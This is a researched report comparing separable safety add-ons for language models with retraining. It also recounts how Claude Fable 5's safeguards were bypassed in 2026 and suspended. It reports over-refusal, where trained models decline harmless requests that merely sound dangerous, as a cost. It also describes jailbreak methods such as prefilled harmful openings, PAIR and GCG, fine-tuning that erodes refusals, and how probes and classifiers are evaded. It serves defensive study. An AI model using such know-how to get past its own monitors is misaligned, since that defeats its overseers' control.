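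Ma and colleagues tested the probe on safe and unsafe openings of responses to the same prompts, to check whether it responds to the answer and not just the question. It caught 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of its flags were correct. With equal numbers of each, that means it flagged about 12% of the safe openings. On two safety benchmarks, 3.87% to 7.95% of the adapter's first activations were false alarms. These percentages are shares of activations on mostly risky requests, so they don't give the false positive rate for everyday use.

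The checks also slowed the model. On 20 harmful examples, the average time per reply rose from 7.5 to 8.9 seconds, even though the replies were shorter. And the gate did almost nothing to stop PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. After ten attempts, the success rates with and without SafeRI were both between 24% and 26%.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

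The main experiments for all three designs tested the add-on on the same model it was trained on. In practice, many companies fine-tune a model on their own data, for example to sort news stories or answer medical questions. This data may contain nothing harmful, but it seldom contains refusals either, so training rewards the model for doing the company's task but not for keeping its old refusals.

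A simplified example shows how this can cause damage. Suppose a model refuses when w · x is above 3, where x describes the request and w is (0, 2). A harmful request at (1, 2) scores 4, so the model refuses it. The company's training questions are all at (2, 1) and are all paired with direct answers, so training moves w away from them, say by subtracting half of (2, 1). The new w is (−1, 1.5), so the harmful request scores 2 and the model answers it. If the company's questions had been at (2, −1), at right angles to the harmful request, subtracting half of (2, −1) would have left the harmful request's score at 4.

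The example suggests why some harmless data does more damage than other data. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers have identified the most damaging harmless examples by their effect on training, how unusual they are, and the similarity of their activations. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds biases and hidden correlations in the data as possible causes.

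Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found in *CSULoRA* that safety loss from purely harmless data was "inconsistent across datasets and hyperparameters". To make sure safety loss occurred in their own experiments, they added 1,000 harmful examples to 19,000 harmless ones.

Fine-tuning can directly change a safety module that has been merged into the model's weights, because those are the weights being trained. A separate adapter's weights stay the same, but the activations it receives from the fine-tuned model may differ from those it was trained on.

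### Reusing one adapter after fine-tuning

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, tested whether one safety adapter can serve many fine-tuned versions of a model. To make it, they weakened a copy of a safe model by training it on 320 harmful examples, then trained an adapter that made the weakened copy behave like the original again. They kept the adapter in the 70% of layers that responded most selectively to harmful text. For each fine-tuned model, the weights in those layers become

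W + task update + a × safety update

Only the parameter *a*, which is one number per layer, needs further training. By comparison, relearning a rank-16 update for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would mean adjusting 131,072 numbers.

The researchers used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four harmless tasks: sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Each model trained on 9,000 examples per task. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

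| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the safety adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| Average | 32.21 | 39.91 | 28.44 |

Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate by 7.70 percentage points, and the adapter then lowered it by 11.48 points. Wang and colleagues write both figures with a percent sign in their introduction, but the relative changes were a 24% rise and a 29% fall. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% without the adapter to 90.12% with it.

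The rise varied widely. GLM-4-9B hardly changed on average, and Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on the yes-or-no questions, which fits the inconsistency Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe. The adapter did not fully undo the damage to two models, but it made the other three safer than they were originally, so it adds some protection of its own.

The measured rate of harmful replies depends heavily on the judge. The main judge, a small moderation model, classified about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's replies as harmful. A second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, examined 2,400 replies to a sample of the same requests and classified 80 (3.3%) as harmful, compared with 11 when the adapter was used. The two judges' rates for the fine-tuned model differ more than tenfold, but both were lower with the adapter.

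A further test on Qwen2.5-7B comes closest to answering whether an adapter survives fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, the adapter reduced the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 36.0% without being adjusted for the new model. Recalibrating the layer strengths, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples for each model, reduced it to 34.6%. Most of the protection therefore carried over without recalibration, at least for narrow tasks and plain requests. The adapter requires a model with the same architecture, so a company that switches to a different model family needs a new adapter.

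### Correcting a finished adapter

Sometimes a company downloads someone else's adapter, without the training data, instead of fine-tuning a model itself. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) presents NeWTral, a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and outputs a safer version. It was trained on pairs of adapters for the same professional subject, one trained with safety examples and one without. For each weight matrix in the adapter, NeWTral blends the outputs of a cautious translator, which preserves expertise, and an aggressive one, which lowers attack success more on some models but often damages knowledge.

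Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, NeWTral cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, and accuracy on professional questions fell by 3.7 percentage points. The base models had no refusal training, so NeWTral was adding refusals that the adapters had never contained rather than restoring lost ones. Each base model needs its own version of NeWTral. A company can use it without any data, but training it requires the pairs of adapters.

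Results were weaker on 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, where the share of coherent harmful replies fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, but two became more harmful, by 4 and 6 percentage points. Many of the matrices in those two had not been corrected.

CSULoRA instead corrects adapters with a fixed formula. It compares a model before and after safety training to estimate which directions in the weights matter for safety, then keeps the part of the adapter that lies along those directions and shrinks the rest. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues report that this cut attack success on a small Llama model from 60.6% to 1.7%. When Arazzi and colleagues tested the method on their own adapters, attack success fell only from 54.1% to 43.6%.

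They attribute such failures to the lack of a common safety direction. In their pairs, the change that made an adapter safe in one subject, such as medicine, was almost unrelated to the change that did so in another, such as law (average cosine similarity 0.028). A shared correction may still be possible, because two adapters trained separately can differ for reasons unrelated to safety. SafeGene's single update also worked on four tasks, though those tasks were simpler and the models already had refusal training.

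NeWTral also depends on the adapter's publisher not having prepared for it. An adapter built to undo the correction answered 85.0% of harmful questions after correction, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version.

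## When does an add-on do better than retraining the model?

In the first comparison, the add-on did clearly better than retraining. Retraining has since become more effective and requires fewer resources, and the few tests that apply both methods to the same starting model have had less clear-cut results.

### The adversarial-training comparison

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks on a model and train it to refuse them. Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with R2D2, a model related to Mistral-7B that was trained this way against the GCG attack. The first five rows of the table give attack success rates. All figures are percentages except the MT-Bench scores.

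| Measure | Original Mistral | Adversarially trained | Rerouted Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Requests in other languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Reply begins with a compliant opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
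| MT-Bench score, out of ten | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

The adversarially trained model did better than the rerouted one on GCG, the attack it was trained against, but gave much less protection against PAIR and compliant openings.

The two models had different starting points, which weakens the comparison of ability. Rerouting was applied to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, while R2D2 started from a model trained only to imitate example replies, so part of the gap on MT-Bench may have existed before the adversarial training. *MixAT* (2025) compares R2D2 with a more closely related model, Zephyr-7B. On a 100-point version of MT-Bench, Zephyr scored 61.4 and R2D2 scored 50.2, while their scores on the MMLU knowledge test were almost identical. Zephyr answered 98.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and R2D2 answered 33.6%. Adversarial training therefore probably did make the model worse at conversation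 and much too quick to refuse.

### Latent adversarial training

Training R2D2 took a lot of compute because it had to keep searching for strings of real tokens that made the model misbehave. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations instead. Activations are continuous numbers, so a program can directly calculate which small change would do the most damage.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. If h is the activation vector for a harmful prompt and δ is the perturbation, each training step has two parts:

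1. Choose δ, up to a maximum length, to make a harmful answer to h + δ as likely as possible.
2. Adjust the model's weights to make a refusal of h + δ as likely as possible.

In the older, untargeted version, the perturbation only pushes the model away from the right answer, not towards a particular harmful one.

Suppose a model refuses whenever one activation is above 2. A harmful request puts it at 4, but the perturbation δ can move it by up to 3, which is enough to lower it to 1 and make the model answer. Training could fix this by lowering the threshold to just below 1, but the model would then also refuse a harmless question at 1.5. Training could instead raise the harmful request's activation above 5, without making the model refuse the harmless question. The two steps don't favour the second solution, so training also needs harmless examples.

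Sheshadri and colleagues combined this method with refusal training and perturbations of the input vectors. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the combination needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU hours, and it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the combination reduced the success rate of attacks that supply a compliant opening to the model's reply from 48.8% to 6.8%, while further refusal training alone reduced it to 13.5%. The combination also lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%.

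In their own test, the Llama-3 model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But *MixAT* found that the released version answered only 63.6% of XSTest requests, compared with 98.0% for the original. GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in the first test, which were evidently much easier to recognise as harmless than XSTest's.

MixAT's own method trains a model on harmful requests whose input vectors have been perturbed. Another model first rephrases about half of these requests to be more persuasive. The researchers tried seven kinds of attack, including plain requests, on 40 harmful requests. Every request succeeded with at least one attack against the original Qwen2.5-32B, but only 7.5% did after training. Retraining can therefore protect against attacks absent from the training data, at least automated ones. MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the share of XSTest's harmless, dangerous-sounding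 requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

### Shallow and deep refusals

Refusal training tends to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply, and the arithmetic of token probabilities helps explain why. The probability of a particular harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Suppose a model produces the first token of a harmful answer with a probability of 0.5 and, given that token, the rest of the answer with a probability of 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of 0.45. Training can reduce this to 0.0009 by lowering only the first probability, to 0.001. An attacker who supplies the first token still gets the rest of the answer with a probability of 0.9. Reinforcement learning grades replies that the model writes itself, so it does little to correct this. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal,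 it rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

To lower the second factor too, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training example was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed abruptly by a refusal. They also trained the model to keep giving its original answers to harmless instructions. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

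| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Changed settings for choosing tokens | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The GCG attack still succeeded half as often as before, so shallow refusals explained only part of the model's weakness.

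*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from a method that trains the model in stages. The method suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly overall as standard training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

Unlike a separable add-on, deep refusals need no extra code when the model runs, but ordinary fine-tuning can quickly undo them. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested this on a Gemma-2-9B model that had been trained to give deep refusals. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, the model's refusal rate when its response was started with 100 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 90% to 10%.

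### Tests on the same starting model

Zhang and colleagues also compared deep refusal training with a probe on Gemma-2-9B. At regular intervals during a reply, their program creates a temporary branch of the conversation and inserts into it the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A linear probe reads the activations at this marker. If the probe detects harm, the program stops the reply.

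The researchers supplied the first 500 tokens of harmful answers to requests from four sets. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time, the deeply trained model 47.0% to 61.3%, and the model with the probe 99.7% to 100%. The probe also reduced the average success rate of four ordinary jailbreak attacks from over 50% to 2%. Deep training gave no protection against one of them, AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time against the deeply trained model and 92% against the original.

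This is the clearest result for an add-on, but the test favoured the probe. Qi and colleagues' training recipe covers harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, far short of 500. Zhang and colleagues counted the trained model as refusing only if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its next 50 tokens, whereas the probe only had to flag the text. The attacks also targeted the language model, not the probe.

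The wrongful refusal rates are not directly comparable either. The reported rates on XSTest are 12.8% for deep training and 0.4% for the probe, but the probe's figure counts only its own flags. The original model already refused 14.0% of these requests, and a probe that can only stop replies cannot lower that rate.

Krishna and colleagues' gated adapters and *CLEAR* also had fewer side effects than fine-tuning the same model. But neither fine-tuned model had latent adversarial training or the deeper refusal training described above, so these results show an advantage only over ordinary safety fine-tuning.

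*Decoy Direction Optimization* compares an edit to a few of the model's neurons with several trained defences. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an adaptive attacker with access to the weights succeeded 65% of the time against the edit and 58% against the best trained defence. One run of the edit took 30 to 450 times less compute than the trained defences. Those defences included rerouting as well as latent adversarial training, so the result is better evidence about how much compute training takes than about add-ons as a group.

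### Cost, updates and customer settings

For small models, the difference in training cost between the two approaches is now small. *MixAT* estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs about $192 with R2D2 and $8 with latent adversarial training. At the hourly price implied by the R2D2 estimate, the 20 minutes of GPU time for rerouting would cost about 50 cents. These figures exclude failed runs, the search for good settings and testing.

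Retraining usually adds no overhead when the model runs. A probe adds very little. Zhang and colleagues' probe took about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the reply was. A separate 8-billion-parameter safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token reply. A gated adapter adds more overhead than a simple probe, but Krishna and colleagues estimated it at under 2% for their smaller design and under 8% for the larger one.

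Krishna and colleagues argue that the main advantage of a separable add-on is its independence from the base model. A developer who discovers a new jailbreak can revise the add-on without changing how the model handles other tasks. A children's homework service and a hospital can also share one base model, each with its own adapter or threshold. When the add-on is inactive, the base model answers exactly as it did before.

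They overstate the difficulty of updating a safety-trained model when they say it would require "complete retraining". Qi and colleagues improved a finished model with a few hundred safety examples, and latent adversarial training of Llama-3-8B took under an hour and a half on one GPU. Retesting probably takes longer, because a change to the shared weights can affect every task. An add-on that acts only on flagged requests leaves less to retest, although the developer still has to check how often it acts on harmless requests.

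Developers can also choose how to train a model separately from where to store the result. MixAT stored the result of adversarial training in LoRA adapters, then scaled the adapters by different factors. Scaling factors between 0.5 and 1 gave good protection with little loss of ability, while higher ones caused many more wrongful refusals. A provider could therefore use adversarial training and still offer each customer a different strength of protection.

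Add-ons may also be easier to audit, though this is an inference, and none of these studies measured whether auditors find errors faster with one. A probe produces a score and a threshold for every decision, although the score does not explain why the text seemed harmful. If a module is separable, an auditor can rerun a request with it switched off to see what it changed. With a retrained model, the auditor can only compare two whole models.

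### Refitting after a model update

Retraining can change the activations that an existing probe reads. In the earlier example, a probe with the formula 2x − y − 1 gave a harmful token at (3, 1) a score of 4 and a harmless one at (1, 2) a score of −1. If retraining shifts every activation by (−1, 1), the scores become 1 and −4. The probe still ranks the harmful token higher, so its AUROC doesn't change, but a threshold of 2 would now miss that token.

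In that case, the developer only needs to lower the threshold. A refusal vector calculated as the difference between two averages would need no change, because the shift moves both averages equally. But if the update also rotates the activations, the old probe and vector may point the wrong way, and the developer has to refit both.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantization, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, left probes largely intact, but fine-tuning with small adapters often made them unreliable. The activations usually still contained the information the probe needed, but in a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Training Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples of refusal behaviour lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points.

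Some probes still work after much more training. The probe used by Zhang and colleagues stopped over 99% of harmful continuations even after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca. This may be because Alpaca consists of general instructions, while the Qwen update trained the model directly on refusals, the behaviour most closely connected with what the probe detects.

A probe's threshold needs to be checked separately from its accuracy. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) discusses a case in which earlier researchers found that probes became less accurate at most layers after Qwen2.5-7B's instruction training. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold still stayed within a factor of two. The paper also cites the opposite problem in a compressed model, where a probe flagged fewer requests at the same threshold.

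*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends retesting probes after any change to the weights. If a probe fails, the developer should first try to realign the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labelled examples, and retrain the probe only if that does not work. There is less direct evidence on steering vectors.

Training a model against a probe can also stop the probe from detecting harm, although *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that probes refitted during training could still detect it.

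### Using both

The strongest reason to combine retraining with an add-on is that each may catch what the other misses. As in a cascade of classifiers, the gain depends on how much their mistakes differ. Wrongful refusals from the two also add up, so if the retrained model already refuses too much, the probe needs a high threshold for refusing.

Some add-ons depend on the model already having good refusal training. In a second method from Zhang and colleagues, the program inserts the same assistant marker but has the model write up to 20 more tokens, and stops the original reply if those tokens contain a refusal. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4, a model with strong safety training, refused less than 25% of the time when given 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With this method, it refused over 95% of the time even when given 500 tokens. The method worked less well on models with weaker refusal training.

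Developers can also combine the training objectives. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study mainly about filtering pretraining data, describes training circuit breakers while perturbing activations at six layers. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a calibration step after latent adversarial training to reduce wrongful refusals.

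It is sensible to train the model to refuse requests that no customer should be able to make, and to use separable add-ons for rules that change often or differ between customers. Retraining changes the model's activations, so the developer should finish it before fitting the probes and vectors. A company that uses a model only through a hosted service usually cannot attach a probe, so it has to rely on the provider's safeguards or on text filters.

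### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would start both methods from the same model, give them the same harmful examples and spend the same effort on tuning, which can matter as much as the method. MixAT reran the public code for latent adversarial training on Llama-3, and at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40.0% for the released model. Its version also answered more harmless requests (84.4% against 63.6%), so the two models had a different balance between safety and helpfulness.

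The test should therefore compare attack success when both methods wrongly refuse harmless requests at the same rate, measured on requests that neither method has trained on. XSTest often fails this condition. Zou and colleagues used it in rerouting's retain set, and Wertheizer and colleagues trained AnchorRep on its harmless requests. A gibberish reply to a harmless request should count as a failure to answer.

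Tests should use attacks adapted to each defence and report the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, because the average success rate can be much lower. In MixAT's tests of R2D2, seven kinds of attack had an average success rate of 21%, but at least one worked on 77.5% of requests.

A fair comparison also has to use the same attacks and the same judge. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time in tests by Zou and colleagues, but 7.5% of the time in MixAT's. Studies can even disagree on whether a method helps or hurts. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers greatly improved safety against GCG, whereas *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that they lowered Llama-3's rate of safe replies to GCG prompts from 84% to 65%. *From Detection to Refusal* used this comparison to support its own method, which scored 99%.

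Finally, the researchers should fine-tune both models on harmless data and repeat the test with the old add-on, then again after refitting it. The table summarises the evidence so far.

| Measure | Retraining | Add-ons | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks | Strong against automated attacks in MixAT; deep refusals weaken after long harmful openings | Probe stopped nearly all long harmful openings; rerouting beat R2D2 on average | Attacks adapted to each defence on the same model |
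| Lost capability | Small to large, depending on the method | None from an inactive probe; usually small for gated adapters | Long agent tasks and current reasoning models |
| Wrongful refusals | Often high on harmless requests that sound dangerous | Low for some probes; rerouting can produce gibberish | Both methods at matched attack success, on new harmless requests |
| Training cost | About $8 to $192 for a 7-billion-parameter model | As little as 20 minutes on one GPU for rerouting | Full cost of tuning and testing; costs for leading models |
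| Running cost | Usually none | None if merged; very low for probes; under 2% to 8% for the gated adapters of Krishna and colleagues | Costs in large commercial services |
| Time to update | Training can take hours, but the whole model needs retesting | Developer can replace one module | Measured time from finding a jailbreak to releasing a tested fix |
| Ease of audit | Requires comparing whole models | Separate scores and an off switch | Any direct test with auditors |

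## How well do add-ons hold when attackers can only send prompts?

When a company runs both the model and the add-on, attackers who can only send prompts can't directly access either one. The company can also monitor every request and change its safeguards at any time. Much of the best evidence on this case comes from Anthropic, which has paid people to attack its commercial systems and published the results.

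### Judging the answer together with the question

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise harmful conversations according to a written list of what they should allow and block. In the first version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply. Anthropic's January 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long harmless text, and the prompt classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the reply classifier, which had not seen the prompt.

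Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two of these attacks it scored 32.3% and 49%. The difference between those two scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the conversation after each batch of tokens the model writes.

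To test it, Anthropic offered rewards to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

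Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the separate prompt and reply classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One of the two found against the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

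### A probe in front of a classifier

Anthropic first reduced the compute required by using a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third of the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of the traffic on to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses 0.33 on every exchange and the larger one adds an average of 0.1. The smaller classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the total (0.33 of 0.43 units), so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

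Anthropic therefore replaced it with a linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic made two changes to the usual way of training a probe. The first was to average the scores over 16 tokens, so that neighbouring tokens offset a single odd one, as in the rolling-window design. When the probe is in use, the program replaces the window with a moving average, so it only has to store one number between tokens.

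The second change concerns the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those as harmful too. Anthropic instead weighted each token's share of the training loss by its smoothed score:

weight of token t = e^(smoothed score at t) / sum of e^(smoothed score) over all tokens

If the harmless opening scores −3 and a later harmful passage scores 3, each token in the passage counts about 400 (e^6) times as much as one in the opening, so treating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In an entirely harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the highest score, which is most likely to stop the reply by mistake.

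On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was about 1.4%, almost as low as against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This test was also static, so attackers could not adapt to the probe.

The final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe monitors every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The program then combines the two scores:

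final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75, and the system refuses. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, and the reply continues. Combining the scores helps because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes.

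Google and OpenAI both have designs similar to Anthropic's. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also have two stages. The first stage detects a topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges directly.

### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

The table compares the four systems. The cost of the separate prompt and reply classifiers is set at 100.

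| System | Cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The headline 40-fold reduction in compute is for the last system relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

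Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate by running the final system on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Anthropic compares the flag rate with the 0.38% it reported for its original classifiers in 2025. The rate for a later version of those classifiers was 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is smaller. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. All of these rates include correct refusals, so the false positive rates are somewhat lower.

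Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. This is the lowest discovery rate of the four, but the numbers are small. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

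A bounty programme can miss a universal jailbreak that exists. According to a footnote in the paper, the programme also produced none for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but experts outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. That system had no probe, so the result does not show that the final system has the same weakness. Anthropic also learned during testing that ordinary software bugs could let attacks through, however accurate the classifiers were.

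### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic used this design to release a model that it considered too dangerous to offer without extra protection. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company released two products with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations. The safeguards are thus a separable module that Anthropic can switch off for users it chooses.

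According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cybersecurity safeguards, like the January system, have two stages: a probe on all traffic, then a separate language model. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because such tasks allow the most widespread abuse.

When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, the system usually sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user, instead of refusing. A false positive does less harm this way because the user still gets an answer. An attacker can also still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give, since the safeguard is meant to withhold only the additional ability of Fable 5.

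When no one tried to evade it, the system flagged 407 of 410 runs of a test in which the model tries to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the system may not intervene until a task is under way.

The results of deliberate attacks depended greatly on how hard the attacker tried. One outside partner tested harmful single-message requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed their own jailbreak within a few hours, and it worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with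 other models.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages and return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Some of the tasks were very simple, and Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness.

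In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that this is weaker evidence about Fable 5 than it sounds, because most of the effort went into a public competition against Opus 4.8, which had similar but not identical safeguards. That competition drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. The private competition against Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not write programs to send attacks automatically through the API, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

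Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not claim they were unbreakable. It said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had far greater consequences.

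According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June and shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached abilities that Axios' sources said posed a national security threat. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. It was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

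On 12 June the government placed export controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic in a letter invoking national security authorities. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

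The two sides therefore agree that the researchers got past the safeguards, but disagree about what they gained. Comparing the result with what weaker models can do is a sensible way to judge the danger, and although Anthropic had an obvious interest in its conclusion, other researchers with the same prompts could repeat the comparison. Even if the danger was small, the classifier let through behaviour that Anthropic meant it to block.

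Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure doesn't show how often the classifier would block a new technique. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

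On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. The draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find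 it would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a larger margin, a small jailbreak may unlock only harmless behaviour, which is how Anthropic interprets the Amazon report.

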